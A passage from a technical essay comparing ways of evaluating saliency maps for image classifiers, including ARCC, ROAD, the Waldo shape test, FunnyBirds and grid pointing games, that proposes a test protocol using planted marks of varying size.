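A random map, HalfCAM, and a map with 1 in all but one pixel all scored low on both ARCC and ROAD. ARCC's score, unlike ROAD's, also depends on the map's brightness. When Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in one map to the power 1/8, which makes faint areas much brighter without changing how the pixels rank, ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63 while ROAD stayed at 0.71.

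To test which scores reflect the quality of a map, the researchers made images in which they knew the decisive feature. They placed a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. These shapes formed six classes. Their colour, rotation, size and position varied at random, and some were very small. All six classes used the same range of backgrounds, so only the shape and its fill could reveal the class. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds.

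Domeniconi and colleagues made maps with ten methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, and measured how closely each map matched the shape's pixels. They then checked which scores rose and fell with that match. ARCC tracked it best and Average Drop worst.

The Waldo images are a good test for small features because the background is full of distracting detail. But the published results combine all the shape sizes, so they don't show whether ARCC still works for the smallest ones. The ground truth may also be too narrow for the empty shapes. A network needs the pixels inside a circle to detect that it is empty, so a faithful map might highlight them even though the ground truth covers only the outline.

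The formula gives some reason to doubt ARCC for small features. Suppose a map evenly highlights a 100 by 100 square around the 12 by 12 mark, and the square covers a fifth of the image. The map's ROAD score is 1 and its Complexity is 0.2. If Coherency is also 1, ARCC is 0.92, although less than 2% of the highlighted area is relevant. Complexity lowers the score only slightly because even a large blur around a small mark leaves most of the map dark.

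### What FunnyBirds and image grids can test

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 50,500 generated images of 50 invented bird species, each species with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The software can draw the same bird without one of these parts, and the resulting fall in the network's class score serves as the ground truth for how much that part matters.

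Masking part of an image often produces something unlike the training data. FunnyBirds avoids this problem by including birds with missing parts, such as beaks, in its training images. It can therefore test whether a map ranks several clues in the right order, which a single planted mark can't do. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method and found that all of them were weak at this. LIME was about as good as Integrated Gradients at finding the important parts, but its scores were a poor measure of how important each part was.

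Grad-CAM and the random-masking method RISE tended to miss important parts. Hesse and colleagues suggest that this may be because the parts are fairly small. But they didn't vary a part's size independently of its shape and meaning, so we can't tell from the results at what size a method begins to fail. The test also adds up the scores within each part and compares the total with a threshold. With a threshold of 5%, for example, it would count the mark in the noisy map as unimportant, because the mark's share is only 2.8%.

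Removing one part at a time also undervalues a part when another is enough to identify the species.

Domeniconi and colleagues repeated their comparison of scores on FunnyBirds, where ARCC and ROAD did about equally well and Average Drop was again the worst. ARCC's lead on the Waldo images may be partly because ARCC and the pixel-by-pixel comparison with the shape both penalise blur.

In the grid pointing game, which Rao and colleagues used, a map's positive score should fall on the right photographs in a grid. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) uses two photographs of the target class and two of other classes, so a random map gets 50%. It also adds scores for negative attributions, which should fall on the other two photographs.

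The grid works with ordinary photographs and existing networks, and it shows whether a map distinguishes one class from another. But the target is half the image, or a quarter if only one photograph belongs to the class, so a map can get a perfect score without locating anything inside the right photograph. Evidence for a class might also appear in the wrong photograph. Rao and colleagues ruled this out by giving each photograph its own classifier output. Hesse and colleagues add that the grid itself may be unlike the images the network was trained on.

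Annotated collections come closer to real use. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) brings together eight of them, with subjects including lung nodules and prohibited items in security X-rays. Like the radiologists' outlines, these annotations don't establish what the network used.

### A test protocol for small features

None of these tests varies only the size of a decisive feature. The following protocol would do that with planted marks.

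**The model's output should depend on the mark.** Researchers should run the model on each test image with and without the mark and record the change in output. Random label reassignment makes a network learn the mark, but the mark may not decide the output for every image. If removing the mark from an image doesn't change the output, a map that doesn't highlight the mark is correct. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) makes a similar point about the pointing game, where an explanation method can do only as well as the classifier it explains. The change in output should also be about the same at every mark size, because a smaller mark that has a smaller effect deserves a lower score.

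**Test marks should range from about 0.1% to 10% of the image's area.** On a 224 by 224 image, squares with sides of 7, 12, 22, 39 and 71 pixels cover about 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%. Equal ratios between sizes make it easier to see where a method begins to fail, which may be near the size of a superpixel or a Grad-CAM cell. Ideally, each network trains on all five sizes, so that differences in results between sizes can't come from differences between networks. The marks should appear at random positions, so that patch borders cut through only some of them.

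Test images should show marks of each size at several contrasts, because larger marks are usually easier to see and the watermark experiments suggest that maps tend to highlight visible structures whether or not the network has learned to use them. At one of these contrasts, the mark should stand out no more than the texture around it. Researchers can measure contrast relative to the variation in the surrounding pixels, since a grey square that is obvious on a plain wall may disappear in a Waldo scene. Researchers should also recheck the paired images at every contrast, because a network may not detect the faintest marks.

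A test should include networks that ignore the mark. Researchers can train the same kind of network on images in which the mark is equally common in every class, then compare pairs of images with and without the mark to confirm that it has little effect. A useful method should give the mark a higher score when the network relies on it. To measure this, researchers can repeatedly draw one map at random from each kind of network and record how often the mark scores higher in the map from the network that relies on it. A method that responds only to the mark's visibility would get about 50%.

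**Random maps and an edge filter are useful baselines.** Random maps show the score expected by chance, but they should be as coarse as the method being tested. If the mark lies inside one of 60 patches, a map that picks a patch at random includes it about 1.7% of the time, six times as often as a random pixel hits it. An edge filter shows how well a method could score by outlining whatever stands out.

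**An evaluation should report hits, highlighted area and rank separately**, because a single combined score would hide differences like the one between the superpixel map and the buried map. A map scores a hit if its highest point lies on the mark, with no margin allowed and ties broken at random. The highlighted area is the share of the image that scores more than half the maximum. The rank is the share of the image that scores higher than the mark's median pixel. The superpixel map has an area of 1.7% and a rank of 0%, so it is blurred but points to the right place. The buried map has an area of 10% and a rank of 9.7%, so a user would have to look through thousands of irrelevant pixels before reaching the mark.

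Each result also needs a confidence interval, because hit rates for small marks can be very uncertain. If a method scores no hits in 100 images, its true hit rate could still be about 3%, ten times the chance level for the 12 by 12 mark. *Playing the Network Backward* calculates intervals by resampling its test images 10,000 times and using the same resamples for every method. It compares hits with McNemar's test, which uses only the images where one method hits and the other misses. A test with planted marks should also resample the trained networks, since two networks with the same accuracy may respond to the mark differently.

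Testing five sizes, three contrasts and ten networks, with 100 images per combination, would require 15,000 maps from each method. At 1,000 runs per map, LIME would need 15 million runs, which is manageable compared with the nearly one billion that Pihlgren and Främling used for their whole comparison.
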